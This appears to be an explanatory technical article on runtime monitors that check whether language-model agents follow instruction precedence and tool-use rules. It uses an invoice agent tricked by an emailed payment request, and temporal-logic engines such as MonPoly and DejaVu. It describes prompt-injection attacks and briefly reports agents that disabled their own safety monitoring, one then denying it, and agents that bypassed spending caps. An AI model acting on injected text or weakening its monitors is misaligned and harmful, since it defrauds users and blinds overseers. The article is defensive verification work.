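# Runtime verification of instruction precedence and tool-use rules in language model agents

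## What is instruction precedence, and what does a runtime monitor check?

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software tools, for example to read an inbox, query a database or send a payment. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Some of its instructions come from the company that built the application and some from the person using it. Others appear in the emails and web pages it reads, where anyone may have put them. Instruction precedence determines whose instruction prevails when two conflict. In runtime verification, an older idea from software engineering, a separate program watches a system while it runs and checks its behaviour against an exact rule. A runtime monitor for agents combines these two ideas. It is a program outside the model that reads the record of a run as it grows and reports whether the agent has followed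 the order of authority among its instructions and its rules on tool use.

### How an agent runs

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the public document on how its models should behave, describes how a model receives messages and uses tools, and agents from other companies work in much the same way. The model's input is a list of messages, each with content and a role that names its source: system for OpenAI, developer for the customer who builds an application, user for the person using it, assistant for the model's own output, and tool for the output of a program. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the list as a tool message, and invokes the model again. This repeats until the model marks a message as the end of its turn. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, calls and results.

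The application, not the model, sets the role of each message, so a monitor can rely on the label "tool" to mean that a program produced the message. The label doesn't show who wrote the text inside. For example, an inbox tool returns whatever people have sent, which may include a sentence written to look as if it came from the developer.

For example, an agent that settles a company's invoices might have a developer's rule that it may pay only accounts in the supplier register, unless the finance lead has approved the payment. The user types "settle today's invoices". The agent finds an email in the inbox whose sender asks for payment to a new account, B. It looks up the supplier in the register, and the lookup returns account A. The agent then calls pay(B, 4,800 euros) without anyone's approval.

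Invoice fraud commonly involves changing the bank details. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec describes an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first when the bank details have changed.

### The order of authority

The term "instruction hierarchy" goes back to Wallace and colleagues (2024). *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) cites them for the basic rule that when two instructions conflict, the model should obey the higher-ranking one. Much of the interest in instruction hierarchy comes from security. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, and the attack succeeds when the model follows them over the instructions of the people it works for. Kariyappa and Suh regard many jailbreaks (prompts that persuade a model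 to break its rules) as failures of the same kind.

The core of OpenAI's Model Spec is such an order, which it calls the "chain of command". Roughly, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's summary of the 29 October 2026 revision, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That revision regrouped the whole document around five values and put the chain of command under the first, faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the new text with the old and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The levels below follow the October 2025 wording.

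| Level | Where its instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec alone | Nothing; if two root principles conflict, the model should default to inaction |
| System | The Model Spec and OpenAI's system messages | Root |
| Developer | Developer messages, and some defaults in the Spec | Root, system; developers can also replace the defaults |
| User | User messages, and some defaults in the Spec | Root, system, developer; users can also replace the defaults, but only explicitly |
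| Guideline | The Model Spec alone | Any instruction from a developer or user, even an implicit one |
| No authority | Assistant messages, tool outputs, quoted or untrusted text | Not applicable: the model should treat any instructions in them as information |

To decide which instructions apply, the model should first collect every candidate and assign each the level of the message or section that contains it. It should then drop any candidate that conflicts with the wording or implied intent of an applicable higher-level instruction, is superseded by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. The bottom row of the table has an exception, because text in a tool output counts as an instruction when a higher-level instruction delegates authority to that output.

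The exception matters for the invoice agent because a user who types "settle today's invoices" clearly wants the agent to act on the contents of the emailed invoices, including amounts and due dates. But the user can hardly delegate more authority than they have, and the developer ranks higher, so the rule about the register still applies.

A few of the October 2026 changes affect agents. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from root to user level and added a warning against getting round a restriction by delegation or indirect action. For instance, an invoice agent could not hand the payment to a second agent that has no such rule. According to Cornelißen, preferences that a model infers from context must never override explicit instructions of the same or a higher level. The agent therefore may not skip the register because it has gathered from past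 conversations that the user likes to pay suppliers quickly.

### Conflict and active instructions in symbols

A monitor needs something tighter than prose. Kariyappa and Suh, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, give each message $m$ an authority level $\ell(m)$ (they call it a privilege level) from a totally ordered set:

$$\text{sys} \succ \text{user} \succ \text{history} \succ \text{tool}$$

This scale is coarser than OpenAI's because it has no separate developer level, so the invoice developer's rule has level "sys". It also ranks conversation history above tool output, whereas OpenAI gives the model's own earlier messages no authority. A context $C = [(m_0,\ell_0),\dots,(m_n,\ell_n)]$ is the sequence of messages so far, in chronological order.

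The next step is less obvious. A message is not an instruction or a piece of data once and for all. In Kariyappa and Suh's example, a system prompt forbids the agent to share project details outside the company, and an outsider's email asks when the next model will come out. If the user has asked for a summary of new emails, the question is something to summarise. If the user has asked the agent to respond to new emails, the same words carry an implied instruction to answer, and answering would break the system prompt. So each message has an instruction part $\psi_I(m_i,C)$ and a data part $\psi_D(m_i,C)$, and both depend on the whole context. The set of instructions present in a context is

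$$\mathcal{I}(C)=\{\psi_I(m_i,C)\mid \psi_I(m_i,C)\neq\varnothing\}$$

and each instruction in it inherits the level of its message. Two instructions conflict if one violates the constraints that the other imposes. The constraints include explicit prohibitions, and also an unspoken requirement that actions stay within the scope that higher-ranking parties have authorised. The active instructions are then

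$$\mathcal{A}(C)=\mathcal{I}(C)\setminus\{\,i\in\mathcal{I}(C)\mid \exists j\in\mathcal{I}(C):\ \ell_j\succ\ell_i \text{ and } j \text{ conflicts with } i\,\}$$

In words: take all the instructions, and remove each one that conflicts with some instruction of higher authority.

For the invoice agent, let $m_0$ be the developer's rule, $m_1$ the user's request, $m_2$ the email and $m_3$ the result of the lookup. Because of $m_1$, the email has an instruction part, "pay B". The lookup result is pure data, so there are three instructions. "Pay B" conflicts with the developer's rule, since B is not in the register and nobody approved the payment. It ranks below the rule, so it is not active. The user's request stays active because the agent can settle invoices without paying B. The call pay(B, 4,800 euros) therefore acts on an instruction that is not active. The conflict depends on what the register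 contains, and the trace holds no evidence of it until $m_3$ arrives. A monitor that compared only the wording of the rule with the wording of the email could not detect it.

Under the formula, only an instruction from a strictly higher level can override another, so two conflicting instructions from the same user both stay active. If the user writes "settle today's invoices" and later "hold everything until Monday", the agent cannot follow both. OpenAI avoids this by giving the later message precedence.

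The formula's other oddity appears only with three or more instructions. Suppose the application has a low-ranking default to pay each invoice on its due date, the user writes "pay everything now", and the developer forbids payment before the due date. The developer's rule overrides the user's instruction. The formula also removes the default, because the user's higher-ranking instruction is in $\mathcal{I}(C)$ and conflicts with it, even though that instruction has itself been overridden. Under OpenAI's narrower wording, only an *applicable* higher-level instruction can rule out a lower one, so the default still applies. If the agent pays a week late, a monitor built from OpenAI's definition would report a violation, but one built from the formula would not.

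Neither definition includes a procedure for computing $\psi_I$ or for deciding whether two instructions conflict. Someone has to supply both, as code, human judgement or another model's judgement. This is the problem of grounding, and it accounts for much of the difficulty of monitoring precedence.

### Rules on tool use

Rules on tool use are different because they constrain the calls themselves, though developers often write them into the same prompt. Some rules set the order of calls, such as requiring the agent to query the register before it pays. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives the example that authentication must come before access to data. Other rules restrict arguments, such as requiring the account in the payment to be the one that the lookup returned. A rule may also require approval, so that a payment to an unregistered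 account needs the finance lead's prior approval for that specific payment. Or it may limit the rate, for example to twenty payments an hour. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, suits such rules well.

An agcan break a tool-use rule even when no instructions conflict. It might copy an account number incorrectly and pay a stranger. It can also violate instruction precedence without using a tool, for example by answering in French at the user's request when the system prompt allows only English.

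In the invoice example the two coincide, and the simpler check is enough to catch the fault. A monitor that looks up the account in the payment and finds neither a registration nor an approval can report a violation without having to decide whether the email contained an instruction. This works because the developer's rule is the highest-ranking one that applies and because it concerns a tool call. If the user had set the rule about the register, and the developer's prompt told the agent to pay whatever account the invoice names, the same comparison of account numbers would give a wrong verdict, because the user's rule would no longer be in force. Precedence determines which rules are in force, and therefore which calls the agent may make.

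The exception for the finance lead's approval is part of the developer's rule, so an agent that pays B with that approval is following the rule, and no question of precedence arises. The monitor does need the approval's provenance, the record of where it came from, because a line in the email saying that the finance lead has already agreed is still only text from the sender.

### How well models keep the order

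A monitor would add little if models reliably followed the instruction hierarchy on their own. Researchers usually test this with conversations in which instructions from different sources agree or conflict, and check whether the final response follows the right one. Benchmarks of this kind include IHEval (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and IH-Challenge (Guo and colleagues, 2026). Kariyappa and Suh made both harder by placing harmless chat between the conflicting instructions. In their version of IHEval, they inserted zero, four or eight exchanges between the system instruction and the user message that contradicts it. At each length, they ran 541 examples about observable features of the output, such as casing or word counts, and 1,860 about safety, such as attempts to extract a protected string.

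Compliance generally fell as the distance grew, especially on the rules about output. The models differed considerably on safety: Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, stayed highly compliant at every length, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined modestly, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B failed more often. The most extreme result came from a separate synthetic test on Gemma alone, with a system prompt that allowed only English and a final request for French. Gemma complied with the English-only rule 61.7% of the time with one inserted exchange and never with eight.

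That zero does not predict how the model would handle payments, because a language rule is low-stakes and a model may well treat a polite request for French as a reasonable exception. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in agents' tool outputs, attacks on the same Gemma model succeeded only 3.69% of the time, before Kariyappa and Suh added any safeguard. So the same model can do very badly or fairly well depending on the kind of conflict. All three models are also smaller or older than the best models of late 2026. Still, a 3.69% success rate is high for an agent that handles invoices all day if fraudsters can keep sending emails.

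Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026).

Agents can also go wrong without an outright conflict. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, October 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) adds that one agent removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Such failures fall under the second half of Kariyappa and Suh's definition of conflict, the requirement to stay within the authorised scope. They are harder to check than a breach of a flat prohibition because somebody must first specify what a routine instruction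 authorises.

### Runtime verification

Runtime verification has had its own research community since a first workshop in 2001. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues describe it as a lightweight but rigorous method that analyses a single execution of a system. Someone specifies the behaviour they want, generates a monitor from the specification, and connects the monitor to the running system to get the information it needs.

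An event is an observation about the system, and a trace is a finite sequence of events. A property is a set of traces, and a specification is the text that describes it. For the invoice agent, the property is the set of runs in which every payment either goes to an account in the register or follows the finance lead's approval of that payment. The run above is not in this set, so the monitor returns the verdict "violated" at the call pay(B, 4,800 euros).

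The designer also chooses which events the monitor receives. Bartocci and colleagues stress the importance of this choice. If the designer includes payments and lookups but forgets approvals, the monitor will raise an alarm at every exceptional payment that the finance lead has approved.

Writing the specification also means resolving ambiguities that are easy to miss in the English sentence. "Pay only accounts in the supplier register" could mean any account in the register, or only the account registered for the supplier that sent the invoice. The first reading allows an agent to pay a cleaning company's invoice into a caterer's registered account.

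Bartocci and colleagues list testing and debugging among the uses of runtime verification, and a team can run the same monitor over test runs before release and live runs afterwards. In live runs, the monitor also checks how the agent handles inputs that the tests didn't cover, such as an email no tester anticipated.

Model checking and theorem proving are ways to prove a property before deployment. Model checking searches all the possible behaviours of a formal model of the system, and theorem proving derives the property by logic, so a successful proof covers every run of the system as modelled. These methods are mostly infeasible for language model agents, partly because randomness in the models' output breaks the methods' assumptions, according to Dantas and colleagues. Runtime verification covers only the runs it observes, so a clean verdict on one run doesn't guarantee the next. However,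 the monitor needs only the trace, not an account of how the language model works inside.

Training changes the model itself and makes good behaviour more likely, but it does not check any particular run. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models do not fully match the document: training lags behind revisions, it sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, it can never cover every situation, and a model may produce the right outputs in training for reasons that lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. A monitor avoids these particular problems because it does not learn, but it also does not improve the agent, which will be just as likely to try to pay account B next time.

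A monitor cannot replace everything that training does. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that, with the October 2026 revision, the company wants models to exercise good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. A monitor needs an exact written rule, and those situations have none. The register rule is about as good a candidate for monitoring as one could hope for. Companies already combine the approaches to some degree. For example, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists both custom rules that users set for its always-on agents and a separate check before those agents act.

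## How are rules about tool calls written in temporal logic and checked step by step?

The invoice agent may pay only accounts in the supplier register, unless the finance lead has approved the payment. To check this rule, a monitor must compare each payment with earlier events in the run, and temporal logic gives "earlier" an exact meaning. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs, represents a run as a sequence of numbered positions with an event at each. It uses the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), and adds operators that refer to earlier or later positions.

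### The operators

| Operator | When it holds at a position | Example rule for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always, $\Box\varphi$ | φ holds here and at every later position | Never delete an invoice: $\Box\neg delete$ |
| Eventually, $\Diamond\varphi$ | φ holds here or at some later position | Send the daily report: $\Diamond report$ |
| Until, $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ | ψ holds here or later, and φ holds at every position before that | Pay nothing until the user confirms, and get the confirmation: $\neg pay\;U\;confirm$ |
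| Weak until, $\varphi\,W\,\psi$ | As "until", but also if φ simply goes on holding and ψ never comes | Pay nothing unless the user has confirmed: $\neg pay\;W\;confirm$ |
| Once, $\blacklozenge\varphi$ | φ holds here or at some earlier position | Query the register before paying: $\Box(pay\to\blacklozenge lookup)$ |
| Since, $\varphi\,S\,\psi$ | ψ holds here or earlier, and φ holds at every position after that, up to this one | Pay only while an approval stands: $\Box(pay\to(\neg withdrawn\;S\;approved))$ |

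"Until" and "weak until" differ only when the awaited event never happens. For example, an agent may be forbidden to pay until the user confirms. If the user never confirms and the agent never pays, the agent has done nothing wrong, but the run still violates the rule written with plain "until", which also requires the confirmation to happen. Prohibitions therefore usually need "weak until".

Two more operators, "next" and "previous" ($\ominus$), move exactly one position. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applies "next" rules to a demonstration from Google's Agent Development Kit, in which three agents share a conversation. After a transfer to the greeting agent, the next tool call must be the one that says hello, and the call after that must hand control back to the weather agent. The checker runs from a hook that fires before every tool call, so each position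 is one call. In ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three roles, every rule held. With a small Llama 3.2 model in two of the roles, some runs broke the order. Because "next" allows nothing in between, adding a harmless logging call between the transfer and the greeting would make the rule fail on a correct run, whereas a rule with "once" would still hold.

### Why most rules look backwards

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, wrote five general rules for agents, covering destructive actions, the removal of protections, payments, sending data out, and changes to devices or settings. All five have the same shape. For destructive actions it is

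$$\Box\,\forall a.\,(destructive(a)\to\blacklozenge\,approved(a))$$

or "always, if this action, then earlier that condition". The shape is so common because developers mostly want to know whether the agent was entitled to act, and the entitlement comes from something that has already happened, such as a login, a lookup or somebody's consent.

When the agent proposes a payment, a monitor can check a past-time rule immediately because everything needed to evaluate it is already in the trace. Havelund, Peled and Ulus point out in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs* that a monitor can detect a breach of such a rule as soon as it occurs, whereas a rule about the future may leave the verdict undecided.

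One can often say the same thing with future operators, but it gets clumsy. "No payment before an approval" is $\neg pay\;W\;approved$, which is equivalent to $\Box(pay\to\blacklozenge approved)$. Now let the finance lead withdraw approvals. The past-time rule only exchanges "once" for "since", as in the last row of the table. The future version needs a second clause, to forbid payments after each withdrawal until the next approval:

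$$(\neg pay\;W\;approved)\;\land\;\Box(withdrawn\to(\neg pay\;W\;approved))$$

Some rules require an action in the future. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) gives the example that a manager must approve every published report within six days. Similarly, an invoice agent might have to enter each payment in the ledger within an hour. A monitor can't report a breach until the hour is over, which it determines from the time stamp of a later event. If the agent pays and then does nothing more, the monitor raises no alarm until another event arrives. A designer can solve this by sending the monitor regular clock events.

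### Data and clock time

The rules so far treat "pay" as a single yes-or-no fact. Real rules concern a particular payee, file or route. For example, the agent may delete file $f$ only if the user approved deleting $f$. First-order temporal logic expresses such rules with facts that carry values, such as $pay(p)$, and with the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds clock time by attaching an interval to an operator. The formula $\blacklozenge_{[0,24)}\,consent(o)$ means that somebody consented less than 24 hours ago to exporting object $o$.

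Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule requiring recent consent for an export on a log they wrote themselves. Consent arrives at hour 0, so an export at hour 12 passes, but an identical call at hour 48 violates the rule because the consent is too old. A new consent at hour 50 makes an export at hour 60 acceptable again. They describe the rule as allowing consents "less than 24 h old", but their formula uses the interval $[0,24]$, whose square bracket also allows a consent exactly 24 hours old. Basin and colleagues have the same mismatch in a 30-day rule, with a round bracket in the formula and a square one in the input file. The mismatch doesn't affect the results in either example, but in a real deployment somebody has to decide whether to allow a call exactly at the time limit.

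MFOTL can also relate values to an ongoing state. In a building-control example, Kekatos and colleagues let an agent set a zone above 28 degrees only during maintenance, when $\neg maint\_off\;S\;maint\_on$ holds.

Rate limits require counting. A rule that allows at most two actuations of a device in six hours counts the actuations in the window $[0,6]$ and reports a violation when the count reaches three. It reports a violation at the third of three actuations at hours 0, 2 and 5, but not for actuations at hours 30, 33 and 40. The formula gives each actuation a serial number because MFOTL works with sets, and a set holds identical facts only once. In an example from Basin and colleagues, a rule limits each customer's withdrawals to $10,000 in 30 days, and Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30. The monitor finds the $12,000 total and reports a violation only if the formula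 distinguishes the two withdrawals by their positions in the log. Otherwise, it counts only one withdrawal of $6,000 and reports nothing.

### The invoice rule, event by event

Let $registered(p)$ mean that a lookup in the supplier register has returned account $p$, and $approved(p)$ that the finance lead has approved paying $p$. Leaving the amount aside for the moment, the rule is

$$\Box\,\forall p.\,\big(pay(p)\to\blacklozenge\,(registered(p)\lor approved(p))\big)$$

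The rule is that an account can be paid at any position only if it was registered or approved at that position or earlier. The monitor checks for an account $p$ that violates this rule by satisfying $pay(p)\land\neg\blacklozenge(registered(p)\lor approved(p))$. To do this, it needs to store only the set $K$ of accounts registered or approved so far.

| Event | New fact | $K$ after the event | Result |
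|---|---|---|---|
| User types "settle today's invoices" | None | Empty | No breach |
| Inbox tool returns the email that names account B | None | Empty | No breach |
| Register lookup returns account A | registered(A) | {A} | No breach |
| Agent calls pay(B, 4,800 euros) | pay(B) | {A} | Violated, for $p$ = B |

"No breach" applies only to the run so far. The verdict on the whole rule stays undecided because a later payment could still break it. The email adds nothing to $K$ because a mention of B in a message is neither a registration nor an approval.

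Now suppose the finance lead approves something between the lookup and the payment. The last column below shows the result under a looser rule, which replaces $approved(p)$ with $\exists q.\,approved(q)$ and so accepts any approval.

| Approval before pay(B) | $K$ at the payment | Result | Result if any approval counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| For account B | {A, B} | No breach | No breach |
| For account C | {A, C} | Violated, for $p$ = B | No breach |

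Under the looser rule, a fraudster would only have to wait until the finance lead approved an unrelated payment. The five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues have the same weakness when the monitor checks them against recorded attacks, because its log keeps each action's type and the number of its recorded chain but drops the arguments. One approval therefore covers every later action in the same chain.

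They also tested a stricter rule that applies the condition to the specific payee. They print it as $\Box\forall p.(transfer(p)\land\neg\blacklozenge known\_payee(p))$. Taken literally, this would require a transfer to every unknown payee at every moment. The part in parentheses describes the violation, and the rule is $\Box\forall p.(transfer(p)\to\blacklozenge known\_payee(p))$.

Binding the approval to the account still leaves a gap, because "once" never expires. After a single approval for B, the agent could pay B every day. Havelund and colleagues meet the same problem with computer files, where a program may close a file only if it has opened the file and not closed it since. The invoice rule can borrow their solution, this time with the amount $a$:

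$$\Box\,\forall p,a.\,\big(pay(p,a)\to\blacklozenge registered(p)\;\lor\;\ominus(\neg pay(p,a)\;S\;approved(p,a))\big)$$

The first payment uses up the approval, so a second payment of the same amount to B is a violation. The "previous" operator is necessary because the agent is paying at the current position, so $\neg pay(p,a)$ is false there. This version still raises a false alarm if the finance lead approves two separate invoices of 4,800 euros from the same supplier. The approvals are identical elements of a set, so they merge into one, and the second payment is flagged. Adding the invoice number to the approval and payment facts prevents this.

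### The update procedure

The monitor doesn't have to reread the trace at every event. Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, use the fact that past-time operators need to look back only one step:

- $\blacklozenge\varphi$ holds now if φ holds now, or if $\blacklozenge\varphi$ held at the previous position.
- $\varphi\,S\,\psi$ holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and $\varphi\,S\,\psi$ held at the previous position.

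Their program splits a formula into its subformulas and keeps two bits for each, one for the previous position (`pre`) and one for the current position (`now`). It works from the smallest subformulas up to the whole. For the invoice rule without data, with `ok` for "registered or approved", each new event triggers these steps:

```
now[3] = ok(event)
now[2] = now[3] or pre[2]        # once ok
now[1] = pay(event)
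now[0] = not now[1] or now[2]    # pay -> once ok
if now[0] is false: report a violation
pre = now
```

The monitor needs eight bits to track four subformulas, however long the run is. The time it takes per event depends only on the size of the formula, and it can discard each event after processing it.

The first event has no previous position, so a designer has to choose how to evaluate "previous" there. Havelund and Roşu assume that the system was in the same state before monitoring began, which makes sense for a gate that is either up or down. Havelund and colleagues treat "previous" as false at the first event. This suits an agent's trace better because an approval is an event, and one at the start of a run doesn't imply that there was another before it.

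With data, each bit becomes a set of values. "Or" turns into union, "and" into intersection and "not" into complement. Write $R_i$ for the accounts registered or approved at position $i$, and $P_i$ for the accounts paid there. Starting from an empty $K_0$, the monitor computes

$$K_i=K_{i-1}\cup R_i,\qquad V_i=P_i\setminus K_i$$

and reports a violation whenever $V_i$ is not empty. The members of $V_i$ are the offending accounts. This is the calculation behind the first table, where $V_4=\{B\}\setminus\{A\}=\{B\}$.

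"Once" includes the current position, so $K_i$ includes $R_i$. This is harmless if events arrive one at a time, but if the agent makes several tool calls in parallel and the log groups them at one position, an approval in the same group as the payment counts as earlier. To prevent this, a designer can log the events separately or put "previous" in front of "once".

### What the monitor has to store

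Checking a formula without data takes a constant amount of memory. *Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* notes that when a formula includes data, the number of values to store can grow without limit as the run gets longer. In the invoice rule, $K$ can never shrink, because the agent might pay any registered account later.

The monitoring tool DejaVu, from Havelund and colleagues, stores the sets compactly. It numbers values in binary in order of first appearance and represents each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests one bit at a time and merges identical branches. It reserves one bit pattern for all values that have not yet appeared, so a finite BDD can represent an infinite set such as "every account that nobody has approved".

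They compared DejaVu with MonPoly, the tool that Basin and colleagues describe, on traces in which many sessions or files are opened before some of them are closed. For a rule about file access with 1.1 million events, DejaVu took 37 seconds and MonPoly took more than 16 hours. But on a harder rule about the order of items in a queue, MonPoly finished a trace of about 10,000 events in 19 minutes, while DejaVu stopped with an error. These traces were meant to strain storage, and an agent's trace is usually far smaller. A thousand international account numbers, at their maximum length of 34 characters, fit in 34 kilobytes. Kekatos and colleagues measured a recent version of MonPoly on logs of agents' tool calls, where it processed at least 52,000 events a second in 8 to 14 megabytes of memory. A language model takes far longer to choose its next call than MonPoly takes to check one, so the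 monitor's speed hardly matters for a single agent. Storage could become a concern for a monitor that follows thousands of agents for months.

Time windows reduce how much a monitor has to store because old facts expire. Schneider, Basin and colleagues built a monitor called VeriMon and proved it correct in *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*. For each "since" or "once", VeriMon keeps a list of time stamps with the values that belong to each. At a new event, it drops the entries that are too old, removes values for which the "since" condition has failed, and adds the new ones. In the 24-hour consent rule, the entry for hour 0 is still in the list at hour 12 and gone by hour 48.

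For rules without a window, *BDDs on the run* describes how DejaVu can automatically forget values that can no longer affect the verdict. It would forget approvals the agent has used up, but the invoice rule would still require it to keep registered accounts. According to Basin and colleagues, MonPoly's memory use grows polynomially in the worst case with the size of the event stream processed so far.

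### Finite traces and automata

LTL originally described systems that run forever, such as operating systems. An agent's run normally ends, so finite-trace LTL (LTLf) interprets the same operators on a trace with a last position. Dantas and colleagues use LTLf to define when an agent's plan is safe. The finite trace matters most for rules about the future. For example, "every invoice is eventually settled" fails if the run ends with an unsettled invoice. "Next" always fails at the last position because no event follows, so LTLf also has a "weak next", which always holds there.

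A program can compile any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves from one to another at each event. *DeepDFA* (2026) writes it as

$$A_\varphi=(2^P,Q,q_0,\delta,F)$$

where $P$ is the set of basic facts, $2^P$ the possible combinations of them at one position, $Q$ the states, $q_0$ the first state, $\delta$ the table of moves, and $F$ the accepting states. A trace satisfies the formula if the automaton is in an accepting state when the trace ends.

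The automaton for $\Box(pay\to\blacklozenge approved)$ needs three states. It starts in "no approval yet", moves to "approved" when an approval arrives, and then stays there. A payment before any approval moves it permanently to "violated". The first two states are accepting. With one invoice at a time, the automaton for "every invoice is eventually settled" needs only two states: "nothing due", which is accepting, and "invoice due", which is not. Being in "invoice due" in the middle of a run doesn't mean that the agent has broken the rule, because it may still settle the invoice.

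While it runs, the monitor stores only its current state. Building the table of moves can take far more computation, because the number of states can be doubly exponential in the formula's length $n$, on the order of $2^{2^n}$. *DeepDFA* notes that the automaton is often quite small in practice. For formulas with only past operators, the translation is exponential, according to *First-Order vs. Second-Order Encodings for LTLf-to-Automata Translation* (2019). This lower figure is plausible because the update procedure above, which never writes out the whole table, keeps a row of $n$ bits that can take at most $2^n$ values, each in effect one state.

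Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* that finite automata of this kind have a canonical minimal form, which is one reason to build the automaton anyway. If two engineers write the invoice rule differently, they can compile both formulas and see whether the minimal automata match.

These automata have no variables, so a monitor can handle multiple accounts by running one copy of the automaton per account, an approach called trace slicing. The number of copies grows with the number of accounts, much as $K$ does.

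### Which rules need history?

Many useful rules can be enforced by checking only the pending call, such as refusing any payment above 10,000 euros or restricting the agent to a list of permitted tools, and several systems for controlling agents work mainly this way. Kekatos and colleagues show the limit of this approach with two runs from the banking part of AgentDojo. Both runs consist of the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the honest run, the money goes to an account that the lookup returned, while in the fraudulent run it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. The last call looks equally ordinary in both, so identifying the fraudulent one requires checking what came before it.

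An ordinary program with some memory could make the same check as a temporal logic formula, for example by keeping a list of accounts that earlier lookups returned. The argument for a formula is that it states the rule in one line with a fixed meaning, and an existing engine can run it. Hand-written code needs a separate version for every application, and an auditor has to read all of them. For a company with one agent and one rule, hand-written code may well be better.

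A simpler alternative for the register rule is a single-call check that queries the supplier register at the moment of payment. It would even catch an account removed from the register an hour ago, which the formula with "once" misses. The same works for approvals if the company keeps them in a database that the agent cannot write to. The check needs the run's history when the evidence exists only there. For example, one rule may require the agent to show the user the amount before the user confirms, and another may forbid it from sending email outside the company after reading confidential files. The second rule is $\Box(send\_outside\to\neg\blacklozenge read\_confidential)$, and it needs the history because the email itself may look innocent.

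Neither kind of check can evaluate rules about what a text means, such as a ban on misleading advice, unless something else first judges the text and passes the result to the monitor as a fact.

### MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu

| Engine | Operators | Data and time | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | Past, and future with a deadline | Quantified data, comparisons, time windows, counts and sums | Negation and quantifiers only where every intermediate result is a finite set |
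| VeriMon | As MonPoly | As MonPoly, but counts and sums only in the later version | As MonPoly; slower |
| DejaVu | Past only | Quantified data, tests for equality; time windows only with an extension | No efficient "less than"; one event per position |

MonPoly's restriction on finite sets affects how people write rules for it. At any position, infinitely many accounts satisfy "if the agent pays $p$, then $p$ is registered or approved", since the agent isn't paying most of them. MonPoly therefore takes the negated rule, which only the offending accounts satisfy. VeriMon has the same restriction. For a similar reason, both tools require the two sides of an "or" to have the same variables, which rules out $registered(p)\lor approved(p,a)$, where only one side mentions the amount. The remedy is to split the condition:

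$$pay(p,a)\land\neg\blacklozenge registered(p)\land\neg\blacklozenge approved(p,a)$$

DejaVu accepts negation anywhere, but the comparison in the 28-degree limit would be hard for it to handle. *First-Order Timed Runtime Verification Using BDDs* (Havelund and Peled, 2020) extended the approach to clock time.

VeriMon was built because monitoring algorithms are complicated enough to contain mistakes. Schneider and colleagues proved its core algorithm correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and then compared it with MonPoly and DejaVu on randomly generated formulas and traces. They found corner cases in which each of the other two departed from the standard meaning of the logic. The verified algorithm is slower. On a formula with past and future operators, VeriMon processed about 4,000 events a second and MonPoly 23,000. Basin, Dardinier and colleagues, in *A Formally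 Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*, later added counts, sums, regular expressions and several optimisations, and proved the new version correct. A newer tool, WhyMon, attaches a proof tree to each verdict, and *A Verified Proof Checker for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* provides a verified program to check the tree. A finance department could use such a tree to see why the monitor flagged a payment.

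The choice of engine seems to matter little for simple rules. Kekatos and colleagues checked one untimed rule against a log of recorded attacks using all three engines and their own checker, and all four raised the same 347 alarms. But all four read the same prepared log, so their agreement doesn't rule out errors caused by tool calls mislabelled during preparation.

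## Can the order of authority among instructions be written as a formula?

A developer can write the register rule before the agent starts. The order of authority is harder to fix in advance because users add and withdraw instructions while the agent works. One solution is to treat instructions as data, as the invoice rule treats account numbers, and write one formula that covers every instruction in the trace. The formulas below are constructed from Kariyappa and Suh's definition of active instructions, the chain of command in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and the past-time operators. Neither source writes its order of authority in temporal logic.

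### Building the formula

Give every instruction $i$ a number $r(i)$ for its authority level, with larger numbers for higher authority. An instruction is in force if somebody has issued it and nobody has revoked it since:

$$inforce(i):=\neg revoked(i)\;S\;issued(i)$$

Following OpenAI's rule on later messages, a later message that contradicts an earlier one at the same level also counts as revoking it, so "hold everything until Monday" revokes an earlier "settle today's invoices".

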